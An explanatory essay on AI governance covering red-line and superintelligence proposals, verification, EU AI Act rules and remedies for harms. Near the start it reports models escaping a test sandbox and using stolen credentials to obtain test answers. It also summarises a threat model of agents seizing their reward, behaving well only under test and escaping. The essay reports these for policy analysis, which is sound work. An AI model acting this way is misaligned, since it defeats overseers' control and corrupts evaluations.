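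Companies already have voluntary red lines, but these are weak because each company decides whether it has crossed its own. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model whose hacking ability reaches a "critical" level until adequate safeguards exist. In July 2026, two of its models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts think this may have crossed the critical line. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did, though it deactivated the unreleased model involved.

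In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement against superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signers as politically different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The preamble, which thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentions economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and possible extinction, so people could sign for different reasons.

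The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the call for it, says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is reasonable, since drug regulators treat new medicines in much the same way. But nobody yet knows how to meet the first condition, so for now the prohibition would act as a ban.

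The conditions are also vague. Hinton and LeCun still disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a consensus might never come. A developer may discover only after training that a model outperforms everyone at most tasks, and by then the developer has broken the rule. An enforceable law would need an earlier warning sign.

Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in an FLI poll wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but some of that 95% may be undecided or want only mild rules.

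Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell chose a different target in *Science* in April 2024. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and would have governments control the resources that such agents require. A long-term planning agent chooses whichever plan it expects to serve a goal best over a long period. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

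1. A developer trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, and people withhold the reward when it misbehaves.
2. A capable enough agent could collect more by seizing control of the reward and keeping people from interfering.
3. Testing cannot safely rule this out. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is over. If the agent cannot tell, a test realistic enough to be informative may also give it a real chance to escape.

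The Hugging Face break-in resembles the second step on a small scale, because the models pursued a good score by bypassing the test, but it doesn't show that they had any longer-term plan. The argument also assumes that training with rewards produces a system that pursues reward for its own sake, which some researchers dispute. If training instead produces a system with ordinary working habits, the system has much less reason to take over. Cohen and his co-authors could reply that nobody knows which kind of system a company will get.

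Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted the most detailed plan, an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which Amodei's approval rules would begin, and require supervision of runs above 10²². Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which training might use half, so 16 unregistered chips would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

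This agreement would let people keep using existing models but forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. That includes research into much more efficient training, because a better method could let someone build a dangerous model while staying under the compute limit. This research would be harder to restrict than nuclear weapons design, which governments already keep secret. Weapons designers are few and work for the state, while thousands of academics and companies work on better training methods, and much of what they discover also makes harmless models cheaper. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling anyway, so the limit would have to come down over time.

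| Proposal | What it forbids | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours that governments have yet to choose | Permanently |
| Superintelligence statement | Developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Cohen and co-authors | Building highly capable long-term planning agents | Until someone finds a way to show that they are safe |
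| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk |

### A request for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not propose a ban. The signers worry that AI systems will soon do most of the work of designing their successors, so that each generation arrives before people can understand the last. They want to be able to slow development later, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

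People with quite different views could therefore sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI by company, now works at OpenAI too. He does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

More than 1,200 people signed the letter within about a day. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, they included about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the highest share at Anthropic, nearly 10%. Senior people were more likely to sign, and those who did included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. The signatures are better evidence of what the field's leaders think than of what its ordinary employees think, because many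 employees may never have considered signing.

Soares thinks the letter is too soft. He argues that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi agrees that the danger is greater than the letter suggests but thinks fewer people would have signed a blunter version. Soares's comparison omits the signers' main difficulty, because a city can close its bridge without worrying that a rival city will open a more dangerous one.

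The companies can't easily solve this among themselves. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI listed antitrust among the obstacles when he signed. The lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI nevertheless called on the laboratories to set up a pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Companies could probably share safety methods at little legal risk, but an agreement on when to train or release models would look like a cartel unless a government approved it. Even a government-approved deal among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

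### How countries could check each other

The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping to an agreement. Training a frontier model requires physical resources that outsiders can measure, mainly chips and electricity. Researchers have proposed four ways to check compliance.

Chip tracking would follow each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. Only a few factories can make such chips, so officials could record nearly all new ones. Inspectors could later pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. The records and inspections would reveal large purchases by unexpected buyers and chips that had gone missing. Tracking would miss chips sold before the records began, and it wouldn't show how chips were used. Smuggling would remain a problem, as it already is under American export controls.

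Spot checks can miss small diversions of chips unless inspectors make many of them. If a country declared a million H100s but secretly moved 1% of them, an inspector who checked 200 chips would have an 87% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But the missing 10,000 chips could pass Scher's limit in less than three days. If only 0.1% were missing, the inspector's chance would drop to 18%, and raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 checks. Even those 1,000 chips could pass the limit in just over three weeks. Tracking therefore has to be nearly complete, and checks frequent, to catch a violation in time.

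Under a registration rule, owners of large computing clusters would declare the clusters' locations and uses. Other countries could compare the declarations with satellite pictures and electricity use. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts including cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide. Sixteen of the same chips use about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car draws. Registration would therefore work well for the largest sites but poorly for small ones, and training spread over many sites could be harder to detect. Satellite pictures also don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

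Inspectors could visit to find out what an owner's chips have been used for. They might compare the owner's records with the power the chips have used, or repeat a sample of the recorded calculations to see whether the results match. These checks would expose an owner who claimed to be forecasting the weather while training a forbidden model. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests an international body for such inspections, modelled on the IAEA.

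Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a secret weapons programme, which was partly in other buildings at the same site. An AI agreement would therefore need to let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Governments will resist this where the same computers do military work, and companies will worry that inspectors might copy their models' weights. Inspectors would also have difficulty telling whether a model has crossed a red line on behaviour, because its weights don't reveal how it will act.

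Whistleblowers can report things that leave little physical trace, such as a hidden site or a forbidden line of research. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and described a huge biological weapons programme that his country had run in breach of a treaty. But by then the treaty had been in force for well over a decade. A government can imprison people who talk, or divide the work so that few employees understand it. If AI models do most of the research, even fewer people may know enough to report it.

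These methods would do little to enforce red lines on military uses. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the software in a command centre needs few chips, and no state will let foreign inspectors examine it. Compliance with such a promise depends mainly on each side's fear that its own machines will make a mistake.

### Whether rivals would cheat

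The usual objection to an agreement is that dishonest countries would continue while honest ones stopped. Nolan describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Some Chinese officials presumably have the same worry about the United States.

The strength of this objection depends on what governments think they would gain by cheating. Suppose a country values leadership in superintelligence at 100 points, a world in which both sides hold back at 60, and losing control of the system at −1,000. If it cheats while its rival holds back, and the chance of losing control is p, it can expect 100(1 − p) − 1,000p points. A government that puts p at 1% expects 89 points and will be tempted to cheat. A government that puts p at 10% expects to lose 10 points and should keep its word even if nobody is watching. Cheating and holding back have the same expected value when p is about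 3.6%.

A country that cheats on an AI ban or slowdown may get a system it can't control, unlike one that cheats on an arms treaty and gets weapons it can use. Governments that come to believe this will have a strong reason to comply. But each government also has to believe that its rival is worried, and a leader who trusts his own engineers may think the chance of losing control is close to zero. Because there is real disagreement about the risk, better evidence about it might do more for an agreement than better inspections.

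Cheating also gains a country only a short lead if its rival is likely to discover it within weeks and resume its own programme. Neither side has to go first, since a treaty can take effect only after both have ratified it and the inspectors are at work. Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that many other countries would then follow.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* answers the objection with historical examples, but they are uneven. The Chemical Weapons Convention led to the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes undeclared weapons, and Syrian forces used sarin again after Syria joined in 2013. The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which was negotiated during the Cold War and had no inspectors. Pasechnik's employers were violating that treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty shows that smaller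 countries can make binding law without the great powers. This helped with landmines because many of the smaller countries had mines to give up, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies that build frontier models.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most encouraging case. Industry had substitutes, so countries gave up little by complying. FLI hopes that controllable AI tools for medicine and energy can similarly substitute for superintelligence. This would work only if the tools brought most of the benefits, but many investors and generals evidently expect more from general-purpose systems.

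A pause in AI training would also be easier to reverse than the destruction of a chemical weapons stockpile, because the chips in a paused data centre can go back to training within days. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later; a country that left an AI agreement could move much faster. Supporters might propose keeping the largest clusters under joint guard or dismantling some of them. This would make the agreement safer, but it would be much harder to persuade the countries that paid for the chips to accept it.

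Some opponents worry more about effective enforcement than about cheating. A body able to stop forbidden computing everywhere would need wide powers to search and punish, and critics quickly said that *Pacing the Frontier* would lead to international tyranny. The letter does not ask for such powers, but an agreement that covered clusters as small as 16 chips would require far more intrusive policing than one limited to giant data centres.

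### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office published. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain thresholds of ability. The signers include Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

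Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the two leading AI powers as taking opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning seems to rule out American support for a strong international inspectorate, at least for now.

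The two countries have been willing to talk directly. After a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned talks for November, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik International quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

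An incident channel between governments would be useful even if no treaty ever followed, although it would not limit anyone's models. If another model escapes during testing and breaks into a Chinese company, a phone call may keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not limit weapons either, and their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles came nine years later.

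France gathered another group of governments and companies on 9 November for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Late signatures may explain the difference, since Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) notes the declaration remains open. China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the meeting.

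The declaration contains some of what supporters of a slowdown want. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides promise to share warnings of serious incidents. But developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and Stanciuc points out that the signers set no common limits on risk. CeSIA, which helps to run the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism is fair, because developers promise to have shutdown mechanisms but don't commit to using them at any particular point.

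UN Secretary-General António Guterres then called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Speaking to the Security Council on 24 November, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty about lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary-general cannot make the United States or China accept these proposals.

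By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on an international set of prohibitions with means of enforcement, which the red lines campaign wanted by the end of the year. The campaign had also described more modest steps for that date, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers to launch them. Neither the Finnish-Norwegian call nor the Paris Call invites or launches negotiations. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking countries to agree on red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Guterres's deadline for a framework is November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's.

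## The case for rules on harms already happening

Many researchers think lawmakers should begin with people who have already been harmed, such as those whom a computer program has wrongly accused of benefit fraud. An agreement to slow down superintelligence would not help them. These researchers favour rules on uses, such as ranking job applicants or making sexual images, that bind the employer, police force or government agency using a system as well as the company that built it. A practical advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to estimate the probability of a harm that has already happened, and the victims can describe it.

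### Two papers behind the argument

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors set out part of the case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Companies were then training language models on ever more text from the internet. Young men from rich countries write a disproportionate share of that text, so a model learns their prejudices. The collections run to hundreds of billions of words, too many for anyone to check. The four researchers compared a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean, but whose fluent text readers still take seriously. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The researchers wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could document, and to consider who might get hurt before they started building.

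The argument about data does not depend on the comparison to parrots, which has become less convincing as models have improved. A very capable model can still learn prejudices from its training data.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, made a blunter point, that many AI products do not work. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had two young children and had to file for bankruptcy; the state took two years to clear him. From a database of over 800 cases that journalists had helped to compile, Raji and colleagues picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or as data-driven had done harm by failing. They sorted the failures into four kinds:

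- Some tasks are impossible. No program can tell from a face whether its owner is a criminal, because faces don't contain that information.
- Engineers make mistakes. Idaho calculated disability assistance with a formula based on records so faulty that the state had to throw out two-thirds of them.
- Some products fail only in use. When somebody asked Google what to do during a seizure, a language model picked out a list of things not to do.
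- Sellers mislead buyers. Amazon marketed face recognition to police with the required confidence set at 80% or 85%. Campaigners who used the default setting found that it matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that police should use at least 95%, but that advice was in manuals that users hadn't read.

Raji and colleagues treat such failures as a main source of harm because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Its users lose nothing if it is withdrawn, so nearly all the harm it does is unnecessary. The researchers think debates about fairness often skip the question of whether a product works. American auditors of hiring tools, for example, usually check the "four-fifths rule", under which a tool should select applicants from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group it selects most often. A tool that picked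 applicants at random would pass, even though it would be useless to the employer.

The 283 cases cannot show how often AI products fail, because journalists seldom record the ones that work. Some of the government programs also used simple formulas rather than deep learning. Supporters of rules on uses can reasonably answer that Russell's bankruptcy would have been the same either way. Raji and colleagues were less convincing about the future. They called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", and four years later models were breaking out of their test environments. (Whether such fears distract lawmakers from people like Russell is a separate dispute.)

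### What researchers have measured

Facial recognition still fails much as it did in Amazon's case. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software police use to search their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software offered a match anyway. At a low confidence setting, it did so in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. For black women the rate was 9.9%.

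According to the Guardian's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025), police chiefs greatly reduced the software's bias in 2024 by raising the confidence required for a possible match. They reversed the decision after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. A match is only a lead, which officers should check, so tests of the software don't measure how many people the police wrongly questioned. But the episode is good evidence that rules should bind users as well as developers, because the police chose the setting.

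Other products do harm while working as their makers intended. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had produced in 11 days. About 65% of the sample were sexualised and about 100 images appeared to sexualise children, which suggests totals of roughly 3 million and 23,000. Sampling error could shift the first estimate by about 1% and the second by about 20%. The definition matters more, because the group counted people in swimwear and did not establish how many had consented. Victims are even harder to count. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that Germany lacks reliable data on digital violence against women.

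Manipulation by chatbots is subtler. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors, examined 1,200 farewells on the six most popular companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. It found that the apps answered about 37% of goodbyes with guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or another tactic to keep the user talking. The researchers then tried the same tactics on 3,300 American adults, some of whom sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as people who got a neutral reply. They stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment. The experiment did not measure damage to anyone's health, which would take a much longer study.

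### Banned and high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, the largest attempt to regulate AI by its uses, bans a few of them. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to give people social scores, to infer the emotions of employees or pupils (except for medical or safety reasons), or to build a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

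The Act also forbids manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that keeps a user talking for five more minutes would probably fall outside this ban, unless a regulator could show harm that built up over months.

A longer list covers high-risk uses, which remain legal but carry duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Most other uses carry few duties or none. Since August 2026, for example, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes have had to carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

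### A hiring tool and its duties

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool called Sift, which ranks job applications. Recruitment is on the high-risk list. A company can avoid the duties if its product only does something minor, such as putting CVs into a standard format, but that exception doesn't cover Sift because it profiles people.

Before selling Sift, the software company has to assess the risks, check its training data for bias, and design the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can overrule it. Suppose the company tests Sift on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it shortlists 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which would fail the American four-fifths rule. The AI Act sets no such threshold, but the company must look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and correct them.

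Checking for racial bias is harder because the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus amendment to the Act, lets companies use ethnicity data when no other data will do, provided they protect it and delete it afterwards.

The company then writes instructions, certifies for itself that Sift complies, and registers it in an EU database. No outside evaluator examines a hiring tool before it goes on sale, so this certification is a much weaker check than the approval process Amodei proposed for frontier models.

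The supermarket has duties of its own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor how Sift performs and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. If it used a similar tool on its existing staff, it would have to tell them and their representatives too.

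Human oversight may achieve little. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without its advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. Overseers in real workplaces may also lack the confidence to object. Raji and colleagues quote Idaho officials who heard appeals against the disability formula and felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

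A rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain what part Sift played in the decision. She can also complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, and the EU's AI Office has launched tools for reporting suspected breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. The authority can investigate Sift and fine its maker, but it cannot give her the job. She has to sue for compensation, probably under discrimination law, and the logs may be her best evidence.

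The duties on Sift do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready. It is fair not to punish companies for failing to follow standards that nobody has written, but applicants go without protection for another 16 months because of delays they did not cause.

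Older tools are exempt for longer. If the software company sells one copy of Sift before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the duties. The exemption ends only if the design changes significantly, although tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes. Retraining Sift to remove a bias might count as such a change, so the exemption could discourage a repair that the law is meant to encourage.

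### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU moved faster on sexual deepfakes. Nudification apps turn a photograph of a person into a realistic nude. Euronews (2026) reported that earlier EU law dealt with such images only indirectly, as breaches of privacy and transparency. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could apply to Grok because Grok runs inside X, but may not apply to a stand-alone app. The Digital Omnibus filled the gap with an outright ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

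A ban is easier to justify for these apps than for hiring tools. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament, said the apps exist for "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, most of them women (European Parliament's *AI Act*). If he is right about their purpose, they have no legitimate benefits to weigh against the harm, much as a product that doesn't work has none.

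A seller can break the law by offering a system intended for making such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus mentions refusal training, filters on users' requests and the system's outputs, and procedures for reporting abuse. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

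AlgorithmWatch had called for a ban on AI that can be used to create sexual deepfakes, including general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps. The law is narrower because it leaves developers free to build image generators, which have plenty of honest uses, as long as they add safeguards. It also leaves out several things that victims might expect it to cover:

- Images that do not show intimate parts or sexual acts are outside the ban. Many of the Grok images in the January sample, such as those of people in swimwear, would therefore probably still be legal under it.
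- The test is whether a system produces the images without "significant technical modification". A company that publishes an open-weight model with good safeguards may be in the clear even if a skilled user later strips them out.
- The AI Act does not bind people who use AI for private purposes. A teenager who undresses a classmate with an app has to answer to criminal law instead, while the app's maker answers to the AI Act.

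### Loss of work

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in a short statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The only specific harm in the statement is "large-scale job displacement". It proposes "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people, but no specific rule.

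An economists' warning about AI's implications had nearly 2,000 signatories within days. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the breadth of support to the vagueness of the text. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the warning asks policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed, replied that the industry's pursuit of human-level AI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so someone has to redirect it. Cochrane's objection is strong against steering a whole technology, but much weaker against a rule that employers must tell applicants when software ranks them.

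Evidence of job losses so far is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and two co-authors analysed records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for how each employer was doing. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and found no effect on pay or hours, and their data ruled out an average effect above about 1% (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). Both results could be right, because employers may stop hiring beginners while keeping the staff they have, which would barely change an average over all workers. Models have improved a great deal since both studies.

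Even with clear evidence, job loss would be harder to regulate than a false accusation. An employer who replaces ten clerks with software that works may save more than the clerks lose, so by the usual weighing of gains against losses the harm doesn't count as unnecessary, however bad it is for the clerks. Retraining, unemployment insurance or taxes could share the gains with them, while a fine on the developer would do so only by accident.

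### Models with no single use, and laws that already exist

A manager can paste 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the ten best. The chatbot's developer never sold it as a hiring tool, and critics say it is unclear how a law based on uses would apply to such a product. The AI Act treats whoever puts a general system to a high-risk use as its provider, with all the duties of the company that makes Sift. Here the provider would be the manager's employer, but it cannot inspect the chatbot's training data for bias.

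The Digital Omnibus is meant to help by making the original developer hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The developer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Presumably most developers will put this in their terms of service and managers won't read it. Companies that build hiring tools on somebody else's model are better off, because the model's supplier has to agree in writing to give them the information they need, even if it released the model under an open-source licence.

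Lawmakers could also follow the nudification ban by naming an outcome and requiring safeguards from anyone whose system foreseeably produces it. This works for nude images because a moderator can recognise one, but it would work badly for unfair hiring, where no single rejection looks discriminatory. The EU also places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, so it partly accepts that rules on uses are not enough.

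Other critics think discrimination law already covers the worst cases. An American employer has long been liable for a hiring test that excludes one group much more than others, unless the test is relevant to the job. This applies whether a person or a program scores the test. Job applicants are using this law against Workday, whose software screens applications for thousands of employers. In 2024 a federal judge allowed their case to go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. If the applicants win, a software supplier will be liable for discrimination without any AI statute.

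Employers may be able to defend a biased hiring tool by showing that it is relevant to the job. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that American law would struggle with algorithmic bias because a program that finds patterns in data usually has some statistical validity. Raji and colleagues discuss this argument but doubt that we can assume such validity. If a tool does not predict who will do the job well, the employer cannot use this defence, so asking whether the tool works also helps applicants.

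Discrimination law has a larger gap, because it does nothing about errors that affect everyone equally. Michigan would still have ruined 20,000 people if it had falsely accused men and women of every race at the same rate. Consumer law fills part of this gap. Raji and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. It can also act against practices that cause substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. This test is close to the definition of unnecessary harm. But consumer law is an awkward fit for benefit claimants, because they do not choose or buy the software used to judge them.

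People also need to know that software was involved before they can use discrimination law. A rejected applicant sees their own rejection but not the pattern across thousands of applicants. This is the best reason to add rules on notice and record-keeping to discrimination law.

### Where people can complain

In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (November 2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues asked what people can do when a state government's own AI affects them. The Sanskrit words, borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen, distinguish formal rules from what those rules deliver to people. The researchers collected 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI council. They used a language model to help sort the documents, but people judged what was legally binding.

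North Carolina's agencies must list the AI systems they run, and they must notify people whom those systems may affect. But the policy that requires the notice also says that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to tell a claimant, the claimant can do nothing about the omission. Gaikwad and colleagues found no instrument in force among their documents that gives people a specific right to challenge a decision the state made with AI, or to have an AI error corrected. What a victim can do depends heavily on the kind of harm:

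| Harm | What the affected person can do in North Carolina | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic sexual image made with AI | Sue for damages and destruction of the image; making one of an identifiable minor is a felony | In force |
| Mistake by a professional who used AI | Hold the professional responsible, but not the AI's developer | Proposed |
| AI in a decision about benefits | No AI-specific complaint; a human should make the final decision | Advisory |
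| Other worries about an agency's AI | Send feedback for staff to read | Advisory |
| Loss of work | Join a training programme | Advisory |

The one remedy in force covers harms with a deliberate wrongdoer and an obvious victim. There are only recommendations for harms the state is responsible for. Gaikwad and colleagues do not accuse anyone of bad faith. A governor can order agencies to make lists, but a right to sue requires legislation, and officials told the researchers that staff were already overstretched.

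A benefits claimant in North Carolina can still appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing and then a court. This is real protection, and a quick version of it might have helped Brian Russell. But people who don't know that software was involved have little reason to question it at the hearing. The finding also applies only to North Carolina, since Gaikwad and colleagues read just one report from each of the other 18 states.

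Rights to notice can disappear quickly when they depend on executive policy. The US government told its agencies in 2024 to notify people about AI and let them opt out, then dropped both requirements in April 2025, though it kept human oversight and appeals. A Colorado statute will give consumers rights to notice, correction and human review from January 2027, but only the state's attorney general can enforce them. North Carolina's plan recommends telling benefits claimants about AI by March 2027, but it cites no law or rule that would let a claimant insist on it.

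## The case for gathering evidence before restricting models

Court files document Michigan's false accusations of fraud, but no such record exists for most of the harms that might justify restricting a model itself, such as an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice. Two groups of researchers therefore advise governments to hold off on such restrictions. The groups are easy to confuse, partly because the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan belongs to both. The first wants laws that help uncover evidence, and would accept restrictions if the evidence supported them. The second doubts that restricting models is the right remedy even for a proven danger, and would rather make hospitals, banks and software harder to attack.

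### Disclosure first

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought it was not based on evidence. That month he asked the scholars Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li for advice. They led the work on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out in June 2025 and takes no side on any bill. By then, scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy breaches were well documented. The evidence on hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and mass unemployment was incomplete, and experts who read the same evidence disagreed about whether disaster was months or decades away.

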